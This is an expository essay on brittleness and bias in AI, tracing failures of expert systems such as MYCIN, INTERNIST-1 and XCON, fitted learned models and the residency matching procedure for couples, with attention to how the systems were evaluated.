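# Brittleness and Embedded Bias in AI, from Expert Systems to Deployed Machine Learning

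## Expert systems, learned models, brittleness and bias: the basic ideas

An expert system is a computer program that applies rules or facts from human specialists to problems in one domain, such as reading lung tests or configuring computers. Expert systems were among the best-known products of artificial intelligence in the 1970s and 1980s. Most AI programs in use now are learned models, whose builders fit the program's behaviour to examples instead of writing it by hand as rules. Both kinds of program have been prone to brittleness and bias. Brittleness means failing on cases outside the program's intended scope, usually without detecting that they are outside it. Bias means systematic and unfair disadvantage to some people or groups. Statisticians also use the word for systematic error that need not be unfair to anyone, as when a scale always reads two grams heavy. MYCIN, a Stanford program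 that advised doctors on bacterial infections, became a stock example of brittleness, and an admissions program at St George's, a London medical school, became a stock example of bias.

### Building an expert system

An expert system has a knowledge base, the rules and facts it reasons from, and an inference engine, the general-purpose code that finds the rules relevant to a case and chains them together to reach a conclusion. Early programs mixed the two. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter from the Stanford group that built MYCIN, reports that the first version of the chemistry program DENDRAL kept atomic weights inside a function called WEIGHT, which returned 12 for carbon. Someone had to rewrite the function for each new element or isotope. The group moved such facts into a separate table, where adding an entry took almost no effort, and from then on tried to keep knowledge separate from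 the code that used it.

A programmer, called a knowledge engineer, usually filled a knowledge base by spending many hours with a specialist. Edward Feigenbaum's *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) illustrates the process with PUFF, a program that interpreted breathing tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. The patient breathed through a tube while an instrument recorded volumes and flow rates. PUFF made a diagnosis from these measurements and a few items in the patient's record, such as age and smoking history. Its knowledge of lung diagnosis consisted entirely of 55 IF–THEN rules. Under one rule, roughly, there is strong evidence, with a weight of 0.9 out of 1, that an airway obstruction is emphysema if four conditions hold: the obstruction is at least mild, the lungs' capacity to pass gas into the blood is at least mildly impaired, total lung capacity is at least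 110 per cent of the predicted value, and the share of air left in the lungs after breathing out is at least 10 points above the predicted value.

These rules came from one lung specialist and appeared in no medical textbook. Feigenbaum thought that specialists generally know more than they realize, so an engineer can't get all their rules just by asking for them. The PUFF team instead worked through 100 cases chosen to span the range of lung disease. The engineers wrote down each rule as it emerged, added it to the program and ran more cases. The specialist was sometimes surprised to see a wrong diagnosis follow logically from rules he had supplied. *Knowledge Engineering* describes the same loop for MYCIN. The expert proposes a change, the engineer makes it and reruns old cases to check that nothing has broken, and the expert then tries new cases until something goes wrong. The loop stops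 when a substantial number of new cases have raised no problem, so any gap that those cases don't expose stays in the program.

The team reused MYCIN's inference engine without the rules about infections. The engine reasons backwards from a possible conclusion. It finds the rules that would establish that conclusion and checks their conditions one by one, either against the measurements or by looking for further rules that would settle them. Building PUFF took under 50 hours of the specialist's time. On 150 cases not used to write the rules, PUFF agreed with expert readings between about 90 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely the severity had to match.

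That is an impressive result for 55 rules, but it measures only agreement with a human reader. If the specialist habitually misread some pattern and PUFF's rules repeated the error, it would have counted as a success.

### Fitting a learned model

*Knowledge Engineering* mentions another route, mostly for completeness: a program might extract its own rules from large stores of recorded experience, such as hospital records. Learned models take that route. A hospital that wanted a learned version of PUFF would collect several thousand past breathing tests instead of interviewing a doctor. The measurements from test number $i$ are the input, $x_i$, and the diagnosis a doctor wrote down is the label, $y_i$. A label is the answer attached to a training example, which the model learns to predict.

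Fitting is then a search. The builders choose a family $H$ of candidate formulas, and a training procedure looks for the member $h$ that makes the total error on the training data as small as possible. The computer scientist Aaron Roth (2023) sets the problem out in this form:

$$\min_{h \in H} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h; x_i, y_i)$$

In the simplest case the loss $\ell$ is 0 when the prediction $h(x_i)$ equals the label and 1 when it does not, so the sum counts mistakes. Finding the formula with the fewest mistakes often takes too much computation, so in practice the procedure minimises a loss that is easier to work with, such as squared error, or returns a good solution that may not be the best one.

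A formula flexible enough to memorise its training examples can reach zero error on them and still be useless on new patients. Builders therefore hold some examples back, fit the formula to the rest, and report its error on the held-out examples. This test is the counterpart of PUFF's 150 fresh cases and has the same two weaknesses. The held-out examples normally come from the same collection as the training examples, so a low error rate is little evidence of how the formula will perform on kinds of patients missing from that collection. The same people also labelled both sets, so any habitual error in their labels counts as the right answer in the test too.

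### What McCarthy meant by brittle

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1984) grants that expert systems often perform very impressively in their own domains, but argues that hardly any have the common sense of an ordinary person and that this lack makes them brittle. He uses "brittle" to mean that the programs are hard to extend beyond the range of cases their designers had in mind and that they "usually don't recognize their own limitations".

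Difficulty of extension and failure to recognise limits should be distinguished, because they harm different people and either can occur alone. Difficulty of extension mainly burdens the builders. The WEIGHT function was a small example, which DENDRAL's builders fixed by reorganising the program. Failure to recognise limits endangers whoever relies on the answer. A program that declined every case outside its scope would be much safer than PUFF, though just as narrow. Being easy to extend would not stop a program from giving confident nonsense about cases its rules did not yet cover.

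The narrowness was deliberate. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), reviewing several industrial projects in *Expert Systems*, attributed much of these programs' success to their narrow focus. They also noted that the typical knowledge base often does not specify the limits of its knowledge, which partly explains why a program gives no warning when a case falls outside them. An IF–THEN rule states what follows when its conditions hold. Unless someone adds a rule for when the others do not apply, the inference engine has no basis for concluding that a case is outside its scope. If PUFF's breathing tube leaked and no rule covered leaks, the program would apply the same 55 rules to the false readings as to true ones and produce a diagnosis that read just as clearly.

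McCarthy acknowledged that MYCIN did reasonably well if its user had common sense and understood the program's limitations. So how much a system's brittleness matters depends partly on who uses it.

The "intended scope" of a learned model is harder to define, because nobody listed the cases the model should handle. The nearest equivalent is the range of cases in the training data, which the builders may not know exactly.

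### Three ways for bias to get in

The definition of bias comes from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who examined 17 computer systems for their article *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996), a workshop report, restates it: a system is biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups in favour of others. Discrimination is unfair if it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Under this definition, neither a systematic error with no unfair outcome nor a one-off injustice counts as bias.

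Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted the biases they found by origin. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that existed before the program, and it can enter unintentionally. The workshop report cites research in which software designers unknowingly produced programs better suited to boys than to girls. Technical bias arises from solving a design problem. One voting machine displayed its ballot well above the eye level of short voters, many of whom are elderly women. Emergent bias appears only in use, typically some time after the design is finished, when the users or the surrounding society have changed. The report's example is American educational software that rewards competitive play, which can disadvantage pupils from cultures that prize cooperation.

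The word "unfairly" is important here, and no measurement can settle what counts as unfair. Two people can agree on every number a program produces and still disagree about whether it is biased.

### Couples in the residency match

One program can be both brittle and biased, as the system that assigns new American doctors to hospitals shows. It is a fixed procedure that people wrote by hand, rather than an expert system or a learned model, which makes the failure easy to follow. New medical graduates in the United States take their first jobs as residents, working under senior doctors. By the 1940s hospitals were competing for staff by signing students two years ahead, and in the early 1950s the profession set up a central clearinghouse, now called the National Resident Matching Program. Applicants and hospitals rank each other, and the procedure computes a stable matching, in which no applicant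 and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches.

When applicants apply individually, a simple method always finds a stable matching. Each applicant applies to the top hospital on her list. Each hospital provisionally holds the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. This continues until no rejected applicant has a hospital left to try. (The original procedure worked from the hospitals' side, but the logic is the same.) The method works because a hospital rejects an applicant only for someone it prefers, and replaces that person only with someone it likes even more.

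The economist Alvin Roth later redesigned the procedure with Elliott Peranson. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (Roth and Peranson, 1999) explains how couples upset this logic. Suppose a hospital in Boston rejects one applicant to keep Ann, whose husband Bob has a provisional place across town. Bob's hospital then receives a better application and drops him. The couple want to be together, so they move on to the next pair of jobs on their joint list, and Ann withdraws from the Boston hospital, which now regrets the rejection. With enough such conflicts, there may be no stable matching.

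Few couples entered the match in the 1950s, because almost all graduates were men. *Matching with Couples* (Kojima, Pathak and Roth, 2013) reports that women made up 8 per cent of US medical graduates in 1967–68 and 21 per cent ten years later, and that marriages between graduates became common enough to matter. Each spouse had to submit a separate list, and the couple named one spouse to take priority. They could not say that they preferred two jobs in Cleveland to a superb one in Boston and another in Seattle. During the 1970s, significant numbers of couples began leaving the match to find jobs on their own.

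Both parts of McCarthy's account fit. The procedure was hard to extend because its guarantee rested on every applicant wanting exactly one job. It also gave no warning when it took a couple's two lists and returned two assignments that were bad for them as a married pair. It systematically disadvantaged couples for a reason unrelated to their merits as doctors, which Friedman and Nissenbaum call emergent bias. One could quibble that a couple in 1955 would have fared no better, so the unfairness was there from the start and only its extent emerged later.

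The organisers repaired it in stages. From 1983 couples could rank pairs of jobs, and in 1998 the match adopted Roth and Peranson's new procedure, which repairs instabilities one at a time and adds couples after single applicants because that order caused the fewest problems. No theorem guarantees that it will succeed every year. Kojima and colleagues proved that a stable matching becomes almost certain as a market grows, provided the number of couples grows slowly enough. In their simulations of markets with at least 2,000 places, one existed at least 96 per cent of the time when the number of couples equalled the square root of the market's size. The real match has far more couples than that. NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026) lists 1,258 couples, while the square root of its some 44,000 positions is about 210. The match's record is more reassuring, since 93.0 per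 cent of couples matched in 2026, nearly the same as the 93.5 per cent for final-year students at US schools that award the MD, though these rates don't show how far down their lists couples had to go.

### One failure without the other

Brittleness became bias in the match because the cases outside its scope all belonged to the same sort of people. The cases that other systems can't handle often have no such group in common. When DENDRAL lacked an isotope, a chemist lost a few hours. MYCIN's inadequate advice for cholera, McCarthy's own example, would have endangered any cholera patient who depended on it. Such failures can be serious, even fatal, without disadvantaging one group relative to another on unreasonable grounds.

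Bias is harder to spot when a system has not malfunctioned. The residency match is a mild and disputed example. The original procedure worked from the hospitals' side and, as its design implied, tended to pick the stable matching that hospitals liked best. Student groups objected in the 1990s. Roth and Peranson reran five past matches with applicants making the proposals and found that only about 0.1 per cent of applicants would have received a different job, most of them a better one. The board adopted the change anyway, partly because the few people affected might care a great deal.

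Learned models have a more troubling version of this problem, because their labels may record something other than what the builders care about. Aaron Roth gives the example of a model meant to predict who will commit a crime, whose labels record who was arrested. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the model that best fits the labels will rate that group as more dangerous, even though every step of the fitting worked correctly. Fitting such labels more closely can make the problem worse. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) points out that the usual evaluation won't catch this, because it treats the recorded labels as the truth and so makes a model trained on tainted examples look good.

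An expert system could inherit the same prejudice from the specialist who supplied its rules, but at least someone could read the offending rule. The builders of a learned model do not have to interview specialists or write rules to anticipate each case. However, the model will return a prediction for almost any input in the right format, whether or not it resembles the training data. It is therefore unclear which failures were specific to hand-written rules and which recur in systems fitted to data.

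## Why medical expert systems failed outside their domain

MYCIN advised on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Its builders published the format of the rules, transcripts of consultations and a blinded trial, so readers can trace most of its known failures to particular features of the program.

### A consultation with MYCIN

Shortliffe (1976) explains in *Details of the Consultation System* that every MYCIN consultation started from a single goal rule. If an organism required treatment, and the program had considered organisms that no culture had revealed, the program listed the drugs that might work and picked the best. MYCIN began by creating an empty record for the patient and trying to apply this rule. It had no information yet about any organism, so it looked for rules that would establish whether one required treatment.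 One such rule covered organisms associated with significant disease. To use it, the program had to establish that the organism was significant, and another rule made that probable if the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule could work out where a sample came from, so the program printed a question for the doctor.

While backward chaining, MYCIN asked the doctor directly for laboratory results. It first tried to infer matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, and asked the doctor only if its rules could not determine the answer.

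The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a run of the 1978 version on a real Stanford patient, a 34-year-old man, although his doctors did not use the advice. A stained sample of his spinal fluid had shown no organisms, so the program relied on his symptoms and circumstances. Question 35 was whether he had caught the meningitis in hospital. The user typed WHY, and MYCIN printed the rule it was trying to apply. Paraphrased, the rule was that if the patient has bacterial meningitis, the stain shows no organisms, he has not had neurosurgery, he is more than ten days old and he caught the infection in hospital, then there is evidence for several bacteria, including *E. coli* (with a weight of 0.75) and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.5). The user answered yes, so the rule applied. The man was also a burn patient, which under another rule was evidence for *Pseudomonas*.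 MYCIN's final list had four bacteria to treat.

The program then chose drugs using a rule for each organism, which listed possible drugs and the probability that a sample of that organism from Stanford Hospital would respond to each one in the laboratory. For *Pseudomonas*, Shortliffe gives 0.96 for gentamicin and 0.65 for carbenicillin. The program looked for the fewest drugs that would cover every organism on its list and checked them against the patient's allergies and other reasons to avoid them. After 43 questions, it recommended ampicillin and gentamicin, with doses calculated for a 70-kilogram man.

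The user could ask to see any rule, with its author, a justification and a journal reference. One rule about fungal meningitis includes the patient's race as a condition. The printout gives the medical reason and cites a 1976 article, so a sceptical doctor could check the rule.

### Certainty factors

The weights are called certainty factors. They run from −1, when the evidence has effectively disproved a hypothesis, to +1, when it has proved it. MYCIN multiplied a rule's weight by the certainty of its weakest condition. In the sample consultation it recorded 0.74 for *E. coli* instead of 0.75, apparently because it had only reached 0.98 on the infection being bacterial. When two rules supported the same hypothesis with certainty factors $a$ and $b$, it combined them like this:

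$$CF = a + b(1 - a)$$

The second rule closes a fraction $b$ of the gap between $a$ and 1. If $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.5, the gap is 0.4, and adding half of it to 0.6 gives 0.8. The order of the two rules does not affect the result, and further support moves the total towards 1 but never past it.

It's tempting to read 0.8 as "right in eight cases out of ten", but that is a mistake. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that for supporting evidence the number measures a change in probability. If $P(h)$ is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence and $P(h \mid e)$ the probability after it, then

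$$CF = \frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h)}{1 - P(h)}$$

Suppose the evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and that of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The first gets a certainty factor of 0.5 and the second gets 0.75, so a program that ranks hypotheses by certainty factor puts the less probable one first.

The combining formula also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. If both rules respond to the same underlying fact, the formula counts that fact twice. Independence also severely restricts the weights. If one patient in eleven has a disease and one finding supports that diagnosis with a weight of 0.7, then by Adams's argument an independent second finding can have a weight of at most about 0.04, because anything larger would push the probability above 1. The specialists who supplied MYCIN's weights did not have to keep to this limit.

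None of this seems to have harmed MYCIN much. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter from the MYCIN project, reports that two of its members, Clancey and Cooper, varied the certainty factors over a wide range and found the program's decisions hardly changed. Adams thought the method worked because MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and doubted it would do as well in many other fields. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later recommended replacing certainty factors with belief networks, which represent similar links between evidence and hypotheses but obey the laws of probability.

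Better arithmetic for combining certainty factors would not have made MYCIN much less brittle, because a certainty factor measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis on the program's list, not whether the list is adequate for the patient.

### Ten cases of meningitis

In MYCIN's first two evaluations, specialists judged its advice on blood infections, and approval was about 75 per cent in both. The builders were disappointed because they had hoped for 90. But the judges knew they were assessing a computer, and nobody had measured how often they would approve of a human specialist's advice.

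*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) fixed both problems. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital, making sure to include viral, tuberculous, fungal and bacterial infections. Ten prescribers then chose drugs for each case from the same written summary: MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident, a medical student and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that any came from a program.

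The evaluators rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 per cent, with a range from 42.5 to 62.5, and the student scored 30. MYCIN's prescriptions covered every treatable organism, while two of the specialists each missed one once. In the three cases where no majority of the evaluators approved MYCIN's prescription, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half of them preferred a combination of drugs.

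The trial is good evidence that MYCIN could choose drugs for meningitis about as well as a specialist. It is weaker evidence that MYCIN was better, since MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80 and the top-scoring specialist received 50. Two evaluators chosen at random would also disagree about four times in ten on whether a given prescription was acceptable, according to *The Problem of Evaluation*. When the team scored the evaluators' own preferred treatments in the same way, half of the evaluators scored higher than MYCIN, although they may have picked up ideas from the prescriptions they were rating.

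Ten cases are also too few to rule out a fairly serious fault. A program that missed a treatable organism in a quarter of such cases would have about a 6 per cent chance of completing ten without a miss. Yu and colleagues acknowledged the small number, attributed it to the work of rating 100 prescriptions, and mentioned informal tests on several hundred other cases.

The MYCIN trial did not test what the system would do for a patient whose illness its builders had not prepared it for, or whether the doctor using it would notice that the case was outside its scope. Every patient in the trial had meningitis, and someone had already written up the relevant facts. Even a thousand cases chosen in the same way would have revealed nothing about brittleness.

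### What the rules could not express

McCarthy reported that if a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die from loss of fluid long before the two weeks were up.

MYCIN failed outside its domain because it selected drugs, in Shortliffe's words, "only on the basis of the identity of offending organisms". Its goal rule could end in a choice of drugs or in a statement that the patient needed none, and nothing in the rule restricted it to the infections that the builders had studied. Certainty factors would not have helped, because MYCIN treated anything the doctor typed as certain unless the doctor added a lower number. It would have treated a laboratory report of cholera as certain too.

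MYCIN's builders could have fixed this failure. In another session in the *Annotated Typescript*, the program prints "Supportive therapy" beside a viral infection, so advice other than a drug could be attached to an organism. They could have attached "replace fluids" to cholera in the same way. That would have saved the cholera patient, but the program would still have had no representation of why fluids matter, and any other disease that kills faster than its drug works would have needed its own fix.

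MYCIN failed differently with new bacteria. Legionnaires' disease was understood only after the program was finished, and McCarthy noted that MYCIN responded to the name of any new bacterium with "unrecognized response". The program had a fixed list of permitted answers to questions about an organism's identity. Shortliffe describes how it compared the typed answer with the list, then looked for a synonym, then tried correcting the spelling. If all three failed, it displayed sample answers and asked again.

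This failure is relatively safe because the doctor can hardly miss it, but it is only a check on vocabulary. A doctor who could not get past the question might type UNKNOWN, which MYCIN accepted. The program would then try to deduce the organism from the patient's other details, but it could only identify bacteria on its list. Depending on what the doctor typed, the same case could therefore lead to either an obvious refusal or a normal-looking prescription for the wrong infection. Methods designed to make a program decline unfamiliar cases have to examine the case itself.

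McCarthy also listed the things MYCIN could represent, which were bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. The list did not include doctors, hospitals, illness or death. MYCIN handled one patient per run and never compared patients, so it would have been hard to modify the program to learn from its results.

MYCIN also could not represent the course of an illness. It recorded dates and durations, such as how many days a patient had had symptoms, but only as facts about the present case. Its rules led from these facts to a recommendation without predicting what the treatment would do. The specialists had thought about the effects of each drug when they supplied the rules, but only their conclusions went into the program. *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of McCarthy's lecture, points out that a doctor therefore could not ask what would happen if the patient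 were given penicillin, or when the patient might go home. Cholera was harder still, because the drug kills the bacteria while the patient is losing fluid. In 1984 AI had no convenient way to represent everyday knowledge about two processes going on at once, so adding a rule would not have been enough.

### Did a wider knowledge base help?

One obvious response is to add more medical knowledge. A group at the University of Pittsburgh had been doing this since the 1970s with INTERNIST-1, a program meant to cover all of internal medicine. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) reported in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* that about 15 person-years of work had produced profiles of over 500 diseases and a vocabulary of some 3,550 findings. They estimated that this covered 70 to 75 per cent of the major diagnoses in the field.

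INTERNIST-1 scored every disease that might explain some of the patient's findings. A disease gained points for each finding it explained and lost points for expected findings that were absent and for findings it left unexplained. The program then compared the leading disease with its competitors, the other diseases that explained much the same findings. If the leader was at least 90 points ahead, or had no competitor, the program chose it as the diagnosis. Otherwise it asked more questions, and if the answers did not separate the candidates, it printed a ranked list and reported that it could not reach a diagnosis.

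INTERNIST-1 could withhold a diagnosis, which was an advance, but it did so only when two diseases in its knowledge base had similar scores. Miller and colleagues wrote, "The absolute score of the diagnosis does not matter." If a patient's real disease was missing from the knowledge base, the program could still choose a poorly matching disease that scored well above the others.

The evaluation did not test the program on cases outside its knowledge base. The team took difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969, with diagnoses that were confirmed by pathologists or universally agreed. They reviewed 42 cases and excluded 23 because the knowledge base lacked at least one major diagnosis. The 19 cases they kept, 45 per cent of the total, contained 43 major diagnoses. That share is close to what one would expect. If the program covers three-quarters of diagnoses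 and a typical case involves three, it covers all three in 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42 per cent, of cases. The team compared the program with the hospital's own clinicians and the experts who had discussed each case for the journal.

| | Correct and definite | Correct but tentative | Missed | Wrong diagnoses offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERNIST-1 | 17 | 8 | 18 | 11 |
| Hospital clinicians | 23 | 5 | 15 | 13 |
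| Expert discussants | 29 | 6 | 8 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 performed fairly close to the level of the clinicians and well below that of the discussants. Miller and colleagues argued that a case would not be a fair test if its diagnosis was missing from the knowledge base, since the program could not get it right. This is reasonable for studying the program's reasoning, but a doctor on a ward can't screen patients this way without already knowing their diagnoses. The 23 discarded cases could have shown whether INTERNIST-1 gave no diagnosis or a wrong one when it had no information on the patient's disease.

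Even on the cases it covered, the program made some errors that resemble MYCIN's. It could not represent time, so users entered all the findings as one list, regardless of the order in which they had appeared. In one case it attributed a patient's low potassium to a brain disorder that liver disease can cause. Low potassium helps bring on that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. The disease profile did not distinguish causes from effects. Adding more profiles of the same kind would not have corrected this, and Miller and colleagues proposed restructuring the knowledge base around the intermediate steps by which a disease produces its symptoms. They judged the program not yet reliable enough for clinical use.

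By the 1990s doctors could buy diagnostic programs. Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) tested four of them, Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases involving real patients, and each program returned a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, depending on the program. On average, only 19 to 37 per cent of the diagnoses listed were relevant, and the programs typically suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts had considered reasonable. However, each program also suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of, which is useful if the doctor can pick them out from the rest of the list.

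One of the four, DXplain, is still in use, and its knowledge base has grown to more than 2,680 disease profiles. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) tested it on 36 unpublished cases. Given all the findings and laboratory results, DXplain listed the right diagnosis in its top 25 in 26 cases and in its top five in 14. Two language models from early 2024, both since superseded, listed it in their top 25 in 23 and 21 cases, and the differences were not statistically significant. All 36 diagnoses were in DXplain's knowledge base, so missing profiles don't explain its failures. In one case of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, the patient had had chest pain for three weeks, and the disease profile counted such a long history too heavily against the diagnosis.

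A wider knowledge base therefore made it less likely that a patient's disease was missing altogether, which mattered a great deal for a program meant to cover all of internal medicine. But it did not by itself allow a program to represent the course of an illness or to detect that a case was outside its scope. All these programs also lacked the everyday knowledge that McCarthy had in mind, which the Cyc project later tried to write down on a large scale.

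### Relying on the doctor's common sense

McCarthy took seriously the reply that MYCIN might not need the missing knowledge because a doctor could supply it. A physician would presumably know that cholera patients need treatment for diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. When he asked medical experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors for their own computers, some said yes, if somebody kept it up to date. Others said it was nowhere near ready for use except as an experiment, because it did not recognise its own limits. He suspected that the second group had partly absorbed programmers' habit of assuming that users are idiots.

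In the discussion after McCarthy's lecture, recorded in *Common Sense Reasoning*, an audience member proposed that at least two of the three parties (program, physician and patient) need common sense for the patient's safety. McCarthy answered that in MYCIN's case the physician was supposed to supply it, and that it wasn't clear whether the program needed it too.

The reply is convincing for cholera, where the missing advice is in standard textbooks, but much less so for the cases in which a doctor would most want help. Yu and colleagues recommended MYCIN for physicians with limited experience of particular infections, and these physicians are the least likely to notice gaps in its advice. Berner and colleagues faced the same difficulty ten years after McCarthy, concluding that the four commercial programs were suitable for physicians who could use the relevant information and ignore the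 rest.

MYCIN's explanations only partly solve this problem. A doctor could type WHY or HOW to see which rules the program had used and object to a bad one. In the cholera case, tetracycline was appropriate, but the advice was incomplete because MYCIN had no rule about fluids. A list of the rules it had used would not reveal that omission.

MYCIN was probably adequate for infectious-disease specialists, but they had little need for it. Whether it was adequate for general physicians depends on how often their patients fell outside its scope and how often the physicians noticed, and the published trials measured neither.

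### Other obstacles to routine use

Brittleness was only one reason MYCIN never entered routine use, and it may not have been the main one. The program would have needed permanent upkeep, because new diseases, tests and drugs all required new rules. *The Problem of Evaluation* warns that a new rule can interact with old ones and spoil previously good advice. Digital Equipment had the same upkeep problem on a larger scale with the rules it used to configure computers.

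Consultations also took time. The sample patient required 43 numbered questions, some asking for several results at once, and the doctor had to type in details already in the hospital's records. Many doctors at the time had no experience with keyboards and little interest in learning to use them. *The Problem of Evaluation* lists a demanding time commitment and an awkward terminal among the things that can cause a program to fail even when its advice is excellent. It also notes that a research program may need rewriting to run on a smaller machine before anyone can distribute it.

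Liability's role is harder to assess. Yu and colleagues named legal implications, cost and acceptability to physicians as questions their trial left open, which shows they expected trouble but isn't evidence that fear of lawsuits kept MYCIN out of hospitals. Pople, who had helped to build INTERNIST-1, offered an explanation closer to McCarthy's in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems* (1982). He thought doctors had been slow to adopt diagnostic programs largely because the programs treated diagnosis as a well-structured problem, which it isn't.

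A trial on hospital wards might have separated these causes, but *The Problem of Evaluation* acknowledges that essentially no expert system had been formally tested for acceptance by its intended users. The chapter argues that if users reject a program that has already performed at expert level in a structured trial, one can attribute the rejection to the way it communicates with them or to the hardware. That would follow only if the patients on the wards resembled those in the trial. If many did not, doctors might have rejected the program because its advice was bad.

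## Rules and models that go out of date

MYCIN never entered routine use, so its builders never had to keep its advice current for years. Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, had to do this for XCON, a program its factories began using in January 1980 to work out how to assemble customers' orders.

### How XCON configured an order

Digital let customers choose their own components. A typical VAX-11/780 computer had about 90, chosen from a catalogue of about 420, and most orders were one of a kind. Someone had to check that the parts would work together, add whatever the customer had forgotten and decide where everything went in the cabinets. Digital had tried to automate this with conventional programs and failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then built a rule-based program, which he called R1 and Digital called XCON. McDermott's *The Formative Years*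 (1981) recounts its first two years.

Unlike MYCIN, which reasoned backwards from a goal, XCON chained forwards, starting from the order and extending the configuration one step at a time. Its working memory held descriptions of the parts, the configuration so far and the current subtask. On each cycle the inference engine found all the rules whose conditions matched the working memory and applied, or "fired", one of them. Firing a rule changed the memory, and therefore which rules matched on the next cycle. Under one rule that McDermott quotes in *R1* (1980), roughly paraphrased, XCON assigns a two-port disk drive to two controllers if the subtask is assigning devices, the drive is still unassigned and two controllers of the right type are free. A typical order in Digital's acceptance test took 1,056 firings.

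When several rules matched, the engine favoured special cases. If one rule matched all the facts that another matched and at least one more, the more specific rule fired first. This made exceptions easy to add, but it also meant that the effect of a rule depended on which other rules existed. Take a made-up knowledge base with two rules:

1. If a disk drive has no place yet and the main cabinet has room, put the drive in the main cabinet.
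2. If a drive in the main cabinet has no cable, add a short cable.

Digital then brings out an expansion cabinet, and an engineer adds a rule for it:

3. If a disk drive has no place yet, the main cabinet has room and the order includes an expansion cabinet, put the drive in the expansion cabinet.

On an order with an expansion cabinet, rules 1 and 3 both match, and rule 3 fires because it is more specific. The drive now has a place, so rule 1 no longer matches. Rule 2 doesn't match either, because there is no drive in the main cabinet. The technician gets a diagram of a drive with no cable, even though nobody changed the cable rule.

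XCON would have given no warning that a rule was missing. McDermott had removed about 100 rules that tested whether a subtask had reached its goal, on the grounds that when no more rules match, "all that can be done has been done". That is true if the rules are complete, but if a needed rule is missing, the subtask ends just as it would if the work were finished.

### From 750 rules to 6,200

In April 1979, McDermott's prototype had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. By September it had about 750, because handling special situations required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Six experts then checked its output on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes. Ten were in details finer than human configurers normally worked out.

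XCON looked worse in regular use. Between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders, which disturbed people who had expected it to get at least 90 per cent right. The reports divided fairly evenly among five causes: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, data-entry mistakes, and confusion by the person filing the report. Only the first three were faults in XCON, so it probably went wrong on about 24 per cent of orders. That is the same rate as in the test, if each of the 12 mistakes was in a different order. McDermott's explanation was that XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

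Not all complaints about XCON came from gaps in its rules. In July 1980 a factory manager objected that XCON added the missing parts to incomplete orders, which made up about a fifth of all orders. Digital had wanted the program largely to add them. But when a factory received an incomplete order, it assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so a diagram of the completed system was no use. The team changed XCON to configure such orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without.

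A rewrite in 1980, which took about four person-months, cut XCON to about 500 rules, partly by merging redundant ones. New abilities and corrections brought the count up to 850 by December. *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a Digital employee, reports about 1,000 rules a year or so after delivery and 2,500 later. Polit thought upkeep was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Most of the engineers Digital assigned to maintain XCON were not AI experts, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over.

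According to Soloway, Bachant and Jensen in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987, and about half of them changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

The rules changed because the products did. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), who built a similar program for telephone equipment at AT&T, found that some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's. They thought the worst problem was that the programmers couldn't control when the changes came. If the program can't configure a new product on the day the product goes on sale, the company can't use the program to produce valid orders.

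Early on, McDermott could add whole new abilities with almost no change to the existing rules. This became much harder once there were thousands of rules. In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) say one of the main reasons is that large rule bases usually don't specify what each rule is for. A maintainer could read rule 1 above and see what it did, but not that the cabling depended on it. They also wanted to make the rules more predictable by replacing implicit strategies for choosing between matching rules, such as the preference for special cases, with explicit ones.

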